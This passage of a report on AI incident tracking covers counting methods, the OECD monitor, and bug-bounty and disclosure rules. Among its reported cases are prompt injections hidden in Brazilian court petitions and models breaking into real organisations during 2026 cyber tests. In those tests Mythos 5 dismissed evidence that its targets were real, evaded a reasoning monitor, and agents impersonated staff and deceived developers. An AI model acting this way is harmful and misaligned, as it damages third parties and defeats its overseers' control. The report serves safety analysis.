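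The entry is much less helpful to the developer of the underlying language model, because the systems field doesn't name that model. The database's standard fields also don't include the model version, the exact input or the number of attempts, so those details are available only if a source reported them.

Even the outcome is uncertain. The entry relies on a single source, *Report 7314*, from the website of a regional labour court that helped develop Galileu. According to its headline, the system spotted the attempted manipulation and alerted the judge. But OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the same case, states that the hidden command "intentionally misled" the system. A developer would need to know which account is right to decide whether to copy Galileu's defence or investigate why it failed. The court's account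 is closer to the event, but the court has an interest in showing that its tool works. Neither account shows how many similar petitions went unnoticed.

If Galileu did catch the attempt by itself, the case also fits poorly with the guide's rule that a working safeguard usually rules out near harm. The editors may have counted the attempt to corrupt the proceedings as the harm.

In July, a court in Bahia, another Brazilian state, punished a lawyer for trying a similar trick on Galileu, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). This seems to meet the definition of a variant. Editors could also justify a new incident number, since the guide allows one when recording an event as a variant would hide a different place or a different institution's response. The number of recorded prompt injections would depend partly on which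 option they chose.

### Why a count is not a rate

Between May and July 2026, the database added 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters among them as a measure of how often harm occurs. Fewer than 60 are dated within those three months, and the oldest go back to 2020.

One cluster of incidents formed because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, then searched the local press for earlier cases that the international media had missed. Fifteen of the new incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 that he groups as political influence operations. Someone comparing this batch with an earlier one could conclude that AI-driven political manipulation had surged, even though much of the increase came from one editor's research. The search was still worthwhile because it preserved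 cases that would otherwise be hard to find.

Mengesha and colleagues identify three things that a raw count mixes together. In symbols,

*N* = *E* × *h* × *r*

where *N* is the number of recorded incidents, *E* is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, *h* is the share of those occasions that lead to harm, and *r* is the share of harmful events that somebody records. *N* can rise because more people use AI, because AI has become more dangerous or because journalists and editors are paying more attention.

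In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the researchers found that matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They also estimated how many relevant conversations Americans had with chatbots, using figures on ChatGPT's users and on how often its answers were unsatisfactory.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
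| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, although a smaller share of all conversations were harmful. The number of entries rose sixfold, so the number of entries per harmful conversation must have more than tripled. The entries are too few and too varied for a precise figure, since one may describe a single death and another a warning about thousands of users.

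The estimates are rough too. Mengesha and colleagues apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which may behave quite differently. When they allowed for errors in their inputs, their model gave a 59 per cent chance that use had grown while the harm rate had not risen, a 10 per cent chance that the harm rate had risen, and a 32 per cent chance that the trend was unclear. Even so, this estimate is more informative than the jump from 2 to 12.

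Mengesha and colleagues' method works less well for deliberate attacks. Attackers do not announce their attempts, and victims may never notice the failed ones. If two cases of hidden instructions in court petitions become public, there could have been only two attempts or a thousand. When the researchers applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

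### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (potential harms). Much of the difference comes from how material is selected and grouped in each collection.

The AI Incident Database depends on submissions and human editors. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received by then, 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors, so it partly reflects what a small group of people read. The OECD's monitor instead starts from a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

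1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
2. The models classify each article separately. If most articles about an event point to a different label, the event takes that label.
3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.
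4. The software finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor can cover far more news this way, but it collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the system will probably treat later articles as a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company months after a death, the monitor may create a second incident, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database should add the lawsuit to the first.

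In the self-harm study, a search of the monitor produced 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. For 2024, one case remained from eight matches. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but its totals need thorough cleaning before anyone uses them as counts of events.

Both collections also miss many harms. An event appears in either only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, records it and tells somebody, and the account reaches the database. A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily meets these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English may harm people without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the databases still give a reasonable minimum estimate for most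 kinds of harm, because under-reporting probably outweighs double counting.

### Testing language models as classifiers

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records under five taxonomies, so that people can follow trends without reading thousands of reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well models do this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, using only the reports in the database. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm, chose a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and answered three questions about the cause. They also picked one of seven broad risk categories and one of 24 narrower ones. After the reviewers settled their disagreements, MIT compared eight models' answers with the agreed labels.

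For severity and risk level, where the categories have a natural order, MIT used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is how often one rater chose category *i* and the other chose *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. A two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

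Before their discussion, the two experts' agreement scores were only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on risk level, usually labeled "fair" and "moderate". With MIT's original instructions, several models matched or beat the experts' agreement on severity, cause and broad risk category. On the narrower categories, the models that fell short did so by about one incident. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

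MIT then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same classification 94 per cent of the time when it repeated the task, compared with 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

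This is encouraging but weak evidence. MIT tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents used to write them, so they may work less well on others. Where each incident gets only one label, a single changed answer moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points. MIT also compared the models with labels the experts had agreed on after discussion, but compared the experts with each other using their labels from before the discussion. The agreed labels probably contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt, which would make them easier to match. Scoring a third expert against the agreed labels would be a fairer comparison.

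MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some incidents for testing. An AI Incident Database post from April 2025 about a similar tool advised readers to treat the tool's trends as illustrative until they had been validated further. Even if the models improve, the experts' low agreement on severity will remain a problem for any chart showing that incidents are becoming more severe.

### Matching old incidents to new plans

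*Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, by Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (August 2026), describes a way to alert people planning a new system to past incidents. Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks and sponsors the database, developed the method. Kornilova works at Trustible, but the database does not accept payment for posts.

Trustible finds incidents relevant to a company's plans by comparing intended uses. If the company searched for the name of a popular model instead, it could get incidents from many unrelated uses and miss very relevant ones involving a different model. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone could have written it before the system went into service. Another statement summarises what the company wants to do, based on whatever it is willing to disclose. The software then looks for incident statements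 similar in meaning to the company's. A company planning to offer programmers code suggestions could then find an incident in which another firm's tool had produced unlicensed code.

Matching AI systems by purpose seems well suited to harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring, but may be less suited to weaknesses that appear in many settings. An assistant that summarises email and a tool that analyses court petitions have different purposes, so this method might not connect them, even though hidden instructions threaten both. Finding that connection would also require searching by failure mode.

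Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misdescribe a system's purpose. They also warn that finding no matching incidents does not show that a plan is safe, because the database mostly contains events that attracted media or academic attention. They do not report how often the method misses relevant incidents or returns irrelevant ones, and they do not describe any company that avoided repeating an incident by changing its plans after a match.

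Evidence that the database has prevented repeat harms would be hard to collect, since there is no incident to report when a harm is prevented. Researchers could compare similar projects whose teams either received or didn't receive reports of matching incidents, and count how many in each group added a safeguard and how many later failed. McGregor writes in his June 2026 notes that the database's work has enabled thousands of people to build better and safer systems, but he gives no example of a recurrence that it prevented.

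## The Irregular tests of 2026: when several reports are one failure

Nobody can tell whether an incident has happened again without deciding which reports describe the same failure. This proved difficult in 2026, after AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers during tests by Irregular. AI developers hire Irregular to measure how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular told the developers about the break-ins in late July, but they disclosed them separately over seven weeks.

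### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts for its models described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

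After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found three incidents. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it searched the internet for other targets and compromised a real company's application. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

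OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its model had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third-party service, in a similar way to the cases other companies had reported (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google's case came last (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

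| Developer | Disclosure in 2026 | What its models entered | Entry in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations | 1627, 1628 and 1629 |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | None linked to Irregular |
| Meta | 5 August | One third-party service | 1649 |
| Anthropic | 9 September | A third party's system, in January | 1685 |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies, in May | 1700 |

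The Hugging Face break-in does not belong in this table because OpenAI had not given the models in that test direct internet access, and they got it by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw (OpenAI, 2026). News coverage often grouped the cases together. Fortune (2026), for example, described Meta's disclosure as one of a string of similar admissions that included Hugging Face.

### Four ways to count

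Counting by developer gives four cases. This count helps hold each company to account, because each let an outside firm test its models and was responsible for supervising the work. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter with questions about how Meta contains its models, detects unusual activity and authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta has to answer those questions even if the configuration error was entirely Irregular's.

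Counting by outside organisation gives roughly nine: four for Anthropic, one each for OpenAI and Meta, and three for Google. This count matters because each affected organisation needs warning and help. Some of the nine are probably the same organisation, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several customers attacked the same real domain. The developers have not named the organisations, so outsiders can't remove the duplicates. The total also depends on what counts as entering a system. Anthropic counts the security company that Mythos 5 broke into, but not the owners of the other machines that ran the model's malicious software.

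Irregular says the disclosures share one underlying cause and are "not materially separate incidents". Counting by cause is the most useful approach for preventing a repeat, but the count depends on what the cause was. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which its engineers chose a fictional company name that, unnoticed, matched a real domain. CTech reported the same explanation. Yet Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but not the malicious software that Mythos 5 published. All the cases involved unintended internet access, which a testing firm would not fix just by checking its fictional names more carefully.

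Counting press reports gives the largest and least reliable number. The six database entries in the table list 55 reports, but 48 belong to Anthropic's three July incidents, which have 16 each and appear to share them. WIRED's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), for instance, appears under all three. If all 16 are shared, there are at most 22 different reports. Google's entry also covers three companies but has only one report. The press count mainly reflects how much attention an incident received, but it also indicates how much material there is to check.

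### A supplier's error or a recurring behaviour

Irregular argues that the case reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model. The real domain lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily exploit it, and break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Constantin likewise sees one misconfigured test environment as a supplier management problem. Anthropic initially took a similar view, in July calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was part of a simulation.

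In September, Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The researchers also showed the outputs from the attack, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its behaviour was reckless.

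The other models went wrong in different ways. The research model tested whether the internet was real and decided it was inside a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, which Anthropic had presented in July as a hopeful sign. But when researchers reran the transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, so teaching models to recognise real systems would not have been enough to stop it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

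The rarity of the break-ins doesn't settle the question either. In the vast majority of the advanced simulations that Irregular counted, the models stayed inside the test environment. Anthropic instead built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. Irregular's figure measures how often testing led to a break-in across all the advanced simulations, while Anthropic's figures measure how often the models cause severe harm when they can't complete the task legitimately. Anthropic is cautious about its result because the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

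There is less evidence about the other developers' models. OpenAI said in August that its model mistook the website for part of the simulation. Anthropic first accepted this kind of explanation, then doubted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity AI systems* page, Google says Gemini stopped each intrusion once it recognised that the target was real.

Irregular's configuration error can't explain a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given agents internet access for a cyber test, according to its *Incident Report*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* attributes 17 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and many of those by Mythos 5 reportedly involved deceiving real software developers. Unclear instructions may have contributed, because AISI had named several systems as off limits but had not told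 the agents how they could use the open internet. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, told Scientific American that such behaviour seems hard to train out, since the companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent it and still haven't managed to.

If a database merged all the Irregular cases into one entry titled "misconfigured test environment", editors could reasonably mark it as resolved, because Irregular has disabled the test and fixed the connection. Someone looking for models that explain away signs of the real world would not find the entry, and a developer would have no reason to test its next model for that behaviour. Anthropic investigated the behaviour and has added tests for it. It also learned that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

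Filing the cases only under model behaviour, on the other hand, could leave Irregular's other customers unaware that they should check their own test runs. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. Both explanations can be true, so a good record would link each break-in to both the model's behaviour and the poor isolation.

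### How the AI Incident Database divided the case

The AI Incident Database did not merge the cases, but what it counts as one incident varies. Its editors split Anthropic's July disclosure into three incidents, one for each scenario, and kept the four Opus 4.7 runs together. They gave the three companies in Google's case a single incident number. The AISI case also has one number, which covers 19 actions by models from two developers. In mid-November, the database's *Irregular* page did not link to an entry for OpenAI's break-in.

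Counting these entries by developer gives four for Anthropic, one each for Meta and Google, and none for OpenAI. The difference partly reflects how Anthropic searched and reported, though the count could make its models look by far the most dangerous. Anthropic found its January case only because it discovered in August that its first search had missed some transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

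The entries' dates are also misleading. According to the editor's note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), the entry uses the announcement date because Anthropic had not disclosed when the attack happened. The entry for the January incident is dated 9 September and Google's is dated 1 May, so a timeline based on these dates would put the earliest known break-in last.

Editors could not have joined the developers' cases as variants, because the cases involved different AI systems. The page for Irregular partly makes up for this by listing the entries together. Anthropic's September report covers four incidents, and the editors sensibly prepared one abridged copy and linked it to all four, so each break-in keeps its own entry without duplicating the evidence.

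### Whether Incident 1828 repeats the failure

In October 2026, agents from another testing firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, after being given a benchmark task that was impossible to complete. The AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations* page describes the case as Incident 1828. The agents tried to get into non-public parts of the site and impersonated Epoch employees to ask for information about the benchmark. In a later, unapproved test, agents got around a measure meant to redirect them away from the live site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

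The Trajectory Labs incident is clearly a new event, and it does not repeat Irregular's specific mistake. Trajectory Labs is a different company, it was testing alignment, and the database's description mentions no fictional target with an unlucky name. The agents in the later test also had to bypass a barrier, whereas the connection in Irregular's environments was already open.

Described more generally, the failure seems to have recurred. In both cases, a testing firm failed to keep agents away from real systems, and agents that could not complete the task as intended looked for a way outside the test. The research model at Anthropic did this when it couldn't reach its target, and so did the early version of Opus 4.6 in January, after it accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack. A warning about impossible tasks would have been more useful to Trajectory Labs than a warning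 about company names. But we can't tell from the description of Incident 1828 whether the agents knew the website was real, so we don't know whether they shared Mythos 5's habit of dismissing the evidence.

### Text, technique, weakness and event

People who call two reports duplicates may mean any of four things.

| What the reports share | Example | How to find it | Why join them |
|---|---|---|---|
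| Text | One Reuters story on several news sites | Compare the wording | To avoid counting the same evidence twice |
| Technique | Claude and Gemini both got in through weak passwords | Compare the steps of the attacks | To plan tests and defences |
| Weakness | Unintended internet access in Irregular's tests | Investigate the cause | To repair it and warn others |
| Event | Two accounts of Meta's break-in | Compare the dates, places and organisations | To count harm |

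These relationships do not form a hierarchy. One article can describe three events, and one event can involve several techniques. Two attacks with the same technique may succeed because of different weaknesses. A database therefore needs separate links for each relationship, because a single "duplicate" label would lose most of this information. Matching text also causes problems when copies of an attack appear in both training data and tests.

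Software can easily fail to match reports even when they describe the same event. The OECD's automated monitor has two entries for Meta's break-in, both dated 6 August. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's internal systems and lists the harm as economic or to property. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage and lists the harm as reputational. Merging the entries would have made the contradiction obvious, and an editor could have looked into it.

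Anthropic's July incidents also appear twice, in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) from 30 July and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) from 1 September. The monitor's four-day limit on collecting articles probably explains the second entry, but not the two entries about Meta, which share a date.

### Merging 895 reports in three stages

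In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to merge reports of the same event on a larger scale. They collected posts on X in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems acting against their users' wishes or hiding what they were doing. A language model scored the posts for the strength of their evidence, and 895 from October 2025 to March 2026 scored at least 5 out of 9. Many of the 895 described the same events, and 112 were about one agent that deleted a user's emails.

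The first stage, which the researchers call semantic clustering, compares short summaries of the posts. It gives each word or pair of neighbouring words a weight, which is higher if the term is frequent in that summary and rare in the others. Each summary becomes a list of weights, or vector, and the similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The similarity score is 0 if the summaries have no weighted terms in common and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. The software groups posts whose average similarity is at least 0.45, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. Despite its name, this method compares wording more than meaning, so it can fail to group two accounts of one event that use different words.

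To catch such cases, the second stage merges two groups if they mention the same product and the same kind of action (such as Claude and deleting data), all their posts fall within 60 days, and their average similarity is at least 0.15. This made 119 more merges and left 690 groups.

The third stage is a manual review of every group with three or more posts, although the paper's list of software names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. The review found both kinds of merging error: false merges, which join different events, and missed merges, which leave one event in several groups. In the missed merge, two groups described the same OpenClaw agent, which had published a blog post attacking a programmer who rejected its code, and the review combined the two groups.

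The false merges came from chaining. If the software merges group A with B, and B with C, then A and C end up together even if they are months apart and have little in common. Chaining turned six posts about Claude deleting six different users' data into one incident spread over 67 days. The review separated them and also split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents. Splitting added nine incidents and joining removed one, for a final count of 698.

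The Replit correction seems to have gone too far. By the paper's descriptions, two of the five posts are about the same deleted database, two are about the same erased code, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' failures, so there should probably be two incidents, or three with the round-up. The review also treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign of a false merge, but it kept together 11 posts about one deleted home directory that spanned 90 days. That may well be correct, since people discuss a famous case for months, but it shows that dates alone can't determine whether posts describe the same incident.

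Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain, particularly in groups of two posts, which nobody reviewed. False and missed merges push the total in opposite directions, so 698 could be nearly right even if many groups are wrong. A few misplaced posts could not produce the large rise they found in monthly incidents, from 65 to 319, but such errors matter much more to a developer who wants to read every report of one failure.

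The same rules would probably group the Irregular reports incorrectly. Anthropic's three July incidents involve one product family, similar actions and the same announcement, so the software could merge them even though the victims were different. Articles that mention only Meta or only Google might stay separate, even though the same supplier was involved. A round-up like Fortune's, which covers Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face together, could then cause the software to add the Hugging Face break-in to the same group. All the disclosures fall within 60 days, so the time window would not prevent this.

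## OpenAI's safety bounty and FLARE-AI: getting a report to those affected

The developers in the Irregular cases shared a supplier, but each disclosed on its own schedule. An outside tester who finds a flaw in one company's model has a related problem, because other companies' models may have the same flaw. The tester can start with the company's bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. The programme's rules determine which findings the company will reward and whom the tester may tell.

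### What OpenAI's safety bounty accepts

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) lists three areas: the behaviour of agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as suspensions. The rules on agents cover attacks like the contract email. An attacker's text must reliably take over a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. General jailbreaks are out of scope. The table applies the rules to some examples.

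| Finding | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The contract email leaks the document in 12 of 20 attempts | In scope |
| The same email works in 2 of 20 attempts | Out of scope, because it works too rarely |
| An agent deletes a user's files although nobody attacked it | In scope if the tester shows plausible and material harm |
| A prompt makes ChatGPT use rude language | Out of scope |
| One prompt defeats the safeguards on biological weapons | Out of scope, but a private campaign may accept it |
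| ChatGPT summarises a law that does not exist | Out of scope, unless the tester can show direct harm and a specific fix |

The 50 per cent rule helps engineers reproduce a report, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can send more than one email. If each email works one time in ten, seven independent attempts have a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone who sends the email to a million people can do serious damage with an even lower success rate.

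OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts count as proof. Suppose the company tries each attack ten times and accepts those that work at least five times. An attack that works half the time would fail this test in 38 per cent of cases, and one that works 40 per cent of the time would pass in 37 per cent. If testers submit results from 50 or 100 attempts, the weaker attack is less likely to appear to meet the 50 per cent threshold.

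OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its three areas, but only if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Its first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded safety problems with its models for a similar reason. They were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The 2026 programme accepts much more, but a report that a model tends to invent laws, which won a prize at DEF CON, would still be unlikely to qualify. The accepted reports will therefore include few of the failures that are hardest to repair.

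Private campaigns cover some of the excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry questions. Only invited testers could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. If the winning prompt also worked on another company's model, the tester presumably could not warn that company without OpenAI's permission.

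The main change since March is that OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate security bounty in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The article mentions no change to the safety bounty, which had a maximum reward of $7,500 in March, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes, so classifying a leak as a security vulnerability instead of a safety problem could greatly increase the reward.

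### How Anthropic and Google limit their programmes

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which the company asks people to email to a separate address. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also run an invitation-only programme in which testers try to get past its safety filters. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company accepts reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on social media or public forums. This is sensible, because the inventor of a jailbreak may not intend to report it.

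Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. One of its examples of a qualifying flaw, quoted in Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is almost the same as the contract email case. In Google's example, a prompt injection summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and alignment problems through the feedback tools in its products rather than through the bounty, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

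Anthropic asks testers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to anyone else until it has given written confirmation. Its policy sets no date after which they may publish without that confirmation, although it refers them to the guidelines of HackerOne, the company that hosts the bounty. Testers may still report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. Someone who gets around a restriction in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could try the same method on a competitor's tool and report the result there, but could not forward the original report without Anthropic's confirmation.

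Google's general bounty rules, as of February 2025, ask for reasonable notice before publication. They discourage testers from privately telling third parties about a flaw for purposes "other than actually fixing the bug". This wording seems to leave more room to warn another affected company.

Both companies pay only the first person to report a flaw, and Anthropic must be able to fully reproduce that report. Anthropic also pays a single bounty for multiple vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. It is working on a broad repair for ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, and says it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair will fix them. These last two rules group reports by their underlying weakness, which is a reasonable way to spend a bounty budget. But the engineers who test the repair should still keep every distinct attack, since the repair may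 stop some and miss others.

Google pays one and a half times the usual reward for a bug report that includes both a proposed fix and an analysis of the root cause, because the analysis helps it find variants of the bug. A similar bonus for AI flaws could encourage testers to write down why they think an attack works. However, outsiders who can't inspect a model's internals may only be able to guess at the root cause.

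### Why Transluce separates behaviour from security

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 to cover flaws it finds in other organisations' products. The policy treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently.

Under Transluce's policy, a security vulnerability must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the vulnerability could affect other companies' systems, Transluce may warn them too.

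Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, deception and poor handling of mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply the fix in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public.

The distinction makes sense because secrecy is useful mainly when it gives a developer time to fix the problem. If an assistant leaks contracts, early publication would give attackers instructions while users could do little to protect themselves. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, attackers gain little from reading about it, and the developer may not know how to stop it within 60 days, but a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would benefit from knowing. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguishes security vulnerabilities,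 which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come from features that Google wants to keep and can only make harder to misuse at scale.

Some flaws fit Transluce's categories badly. Its policy treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, even though its definition of a vulnerability requires a specific fix. A developer can often block one jailbreak with a filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but the weakness behind it may remain. Transluce would then have to decide whether the filter counts as the fix.

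The policy also allows Transluce to withhold some attack prompts from the developer. For example, a developer that receives all 50 prompts that produce a failure can train the model to refuse only those 50. If Transluce withholds 20 of them, it can use them later to test whether the fix works on prompts the developer has not seen. OpenAI and Anthropic want enough detail to reproduce a problem, and neither company's rules mention withholding examples for a later test.

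### The 2025 proposal for shared arrangements

Transluce's policy binds only Transluce, but in 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed arrangements for the whole field, modelled on software security, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The proposal, which Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, has 34 authors and three main parts.

Testers would use a standard flaw report listing the system, the time of the test, the policies the flaw violates and the steps to reproduce it. For harmful answers, the proposal recommends adding statistics on how often relevant prompts produce them.

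Developers would promise a safe harbour, meaning they would not take legal action against good-faith testers. Testers need this promise because many terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and sending thousands of prompts could break such rules. Longpre and Appel want the promise to hold unless there is evidence that the tester violated the company's rules for research. Anthropic offers a safe harbour but reserves the sole right to decide whether a tester acted in good faith. Transluce may refuse to give advance notice to developers without a reasonable safe harbour, which puts some pressure on them to offer one.

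The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect several developers. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help, including the suppliers of training data, the companies that host models and the makers of applications. An individual tester usually can't reach all of them, partly because outsiders often don't know which products contain a given model. For sensitive flaws, the center would also decide how long to delay publication and handle developers' requests for more time.

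Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes two practices the proposal was meant to replace: testers either emailed a developer privately and heard nothing more, or posted the flaw on social media to shame the company. Longpre argues in the article that neither approach ensures that the flaw gets fixed. The team planned a prototype website for standard reports and was discussing a trial of the coordination center with partners.

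### What the survey of 12 reporting systems found

The prototype became FLARE-AI. Before completing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The table shows eight of these systems alongside FLARE-AI.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Allows anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
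| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

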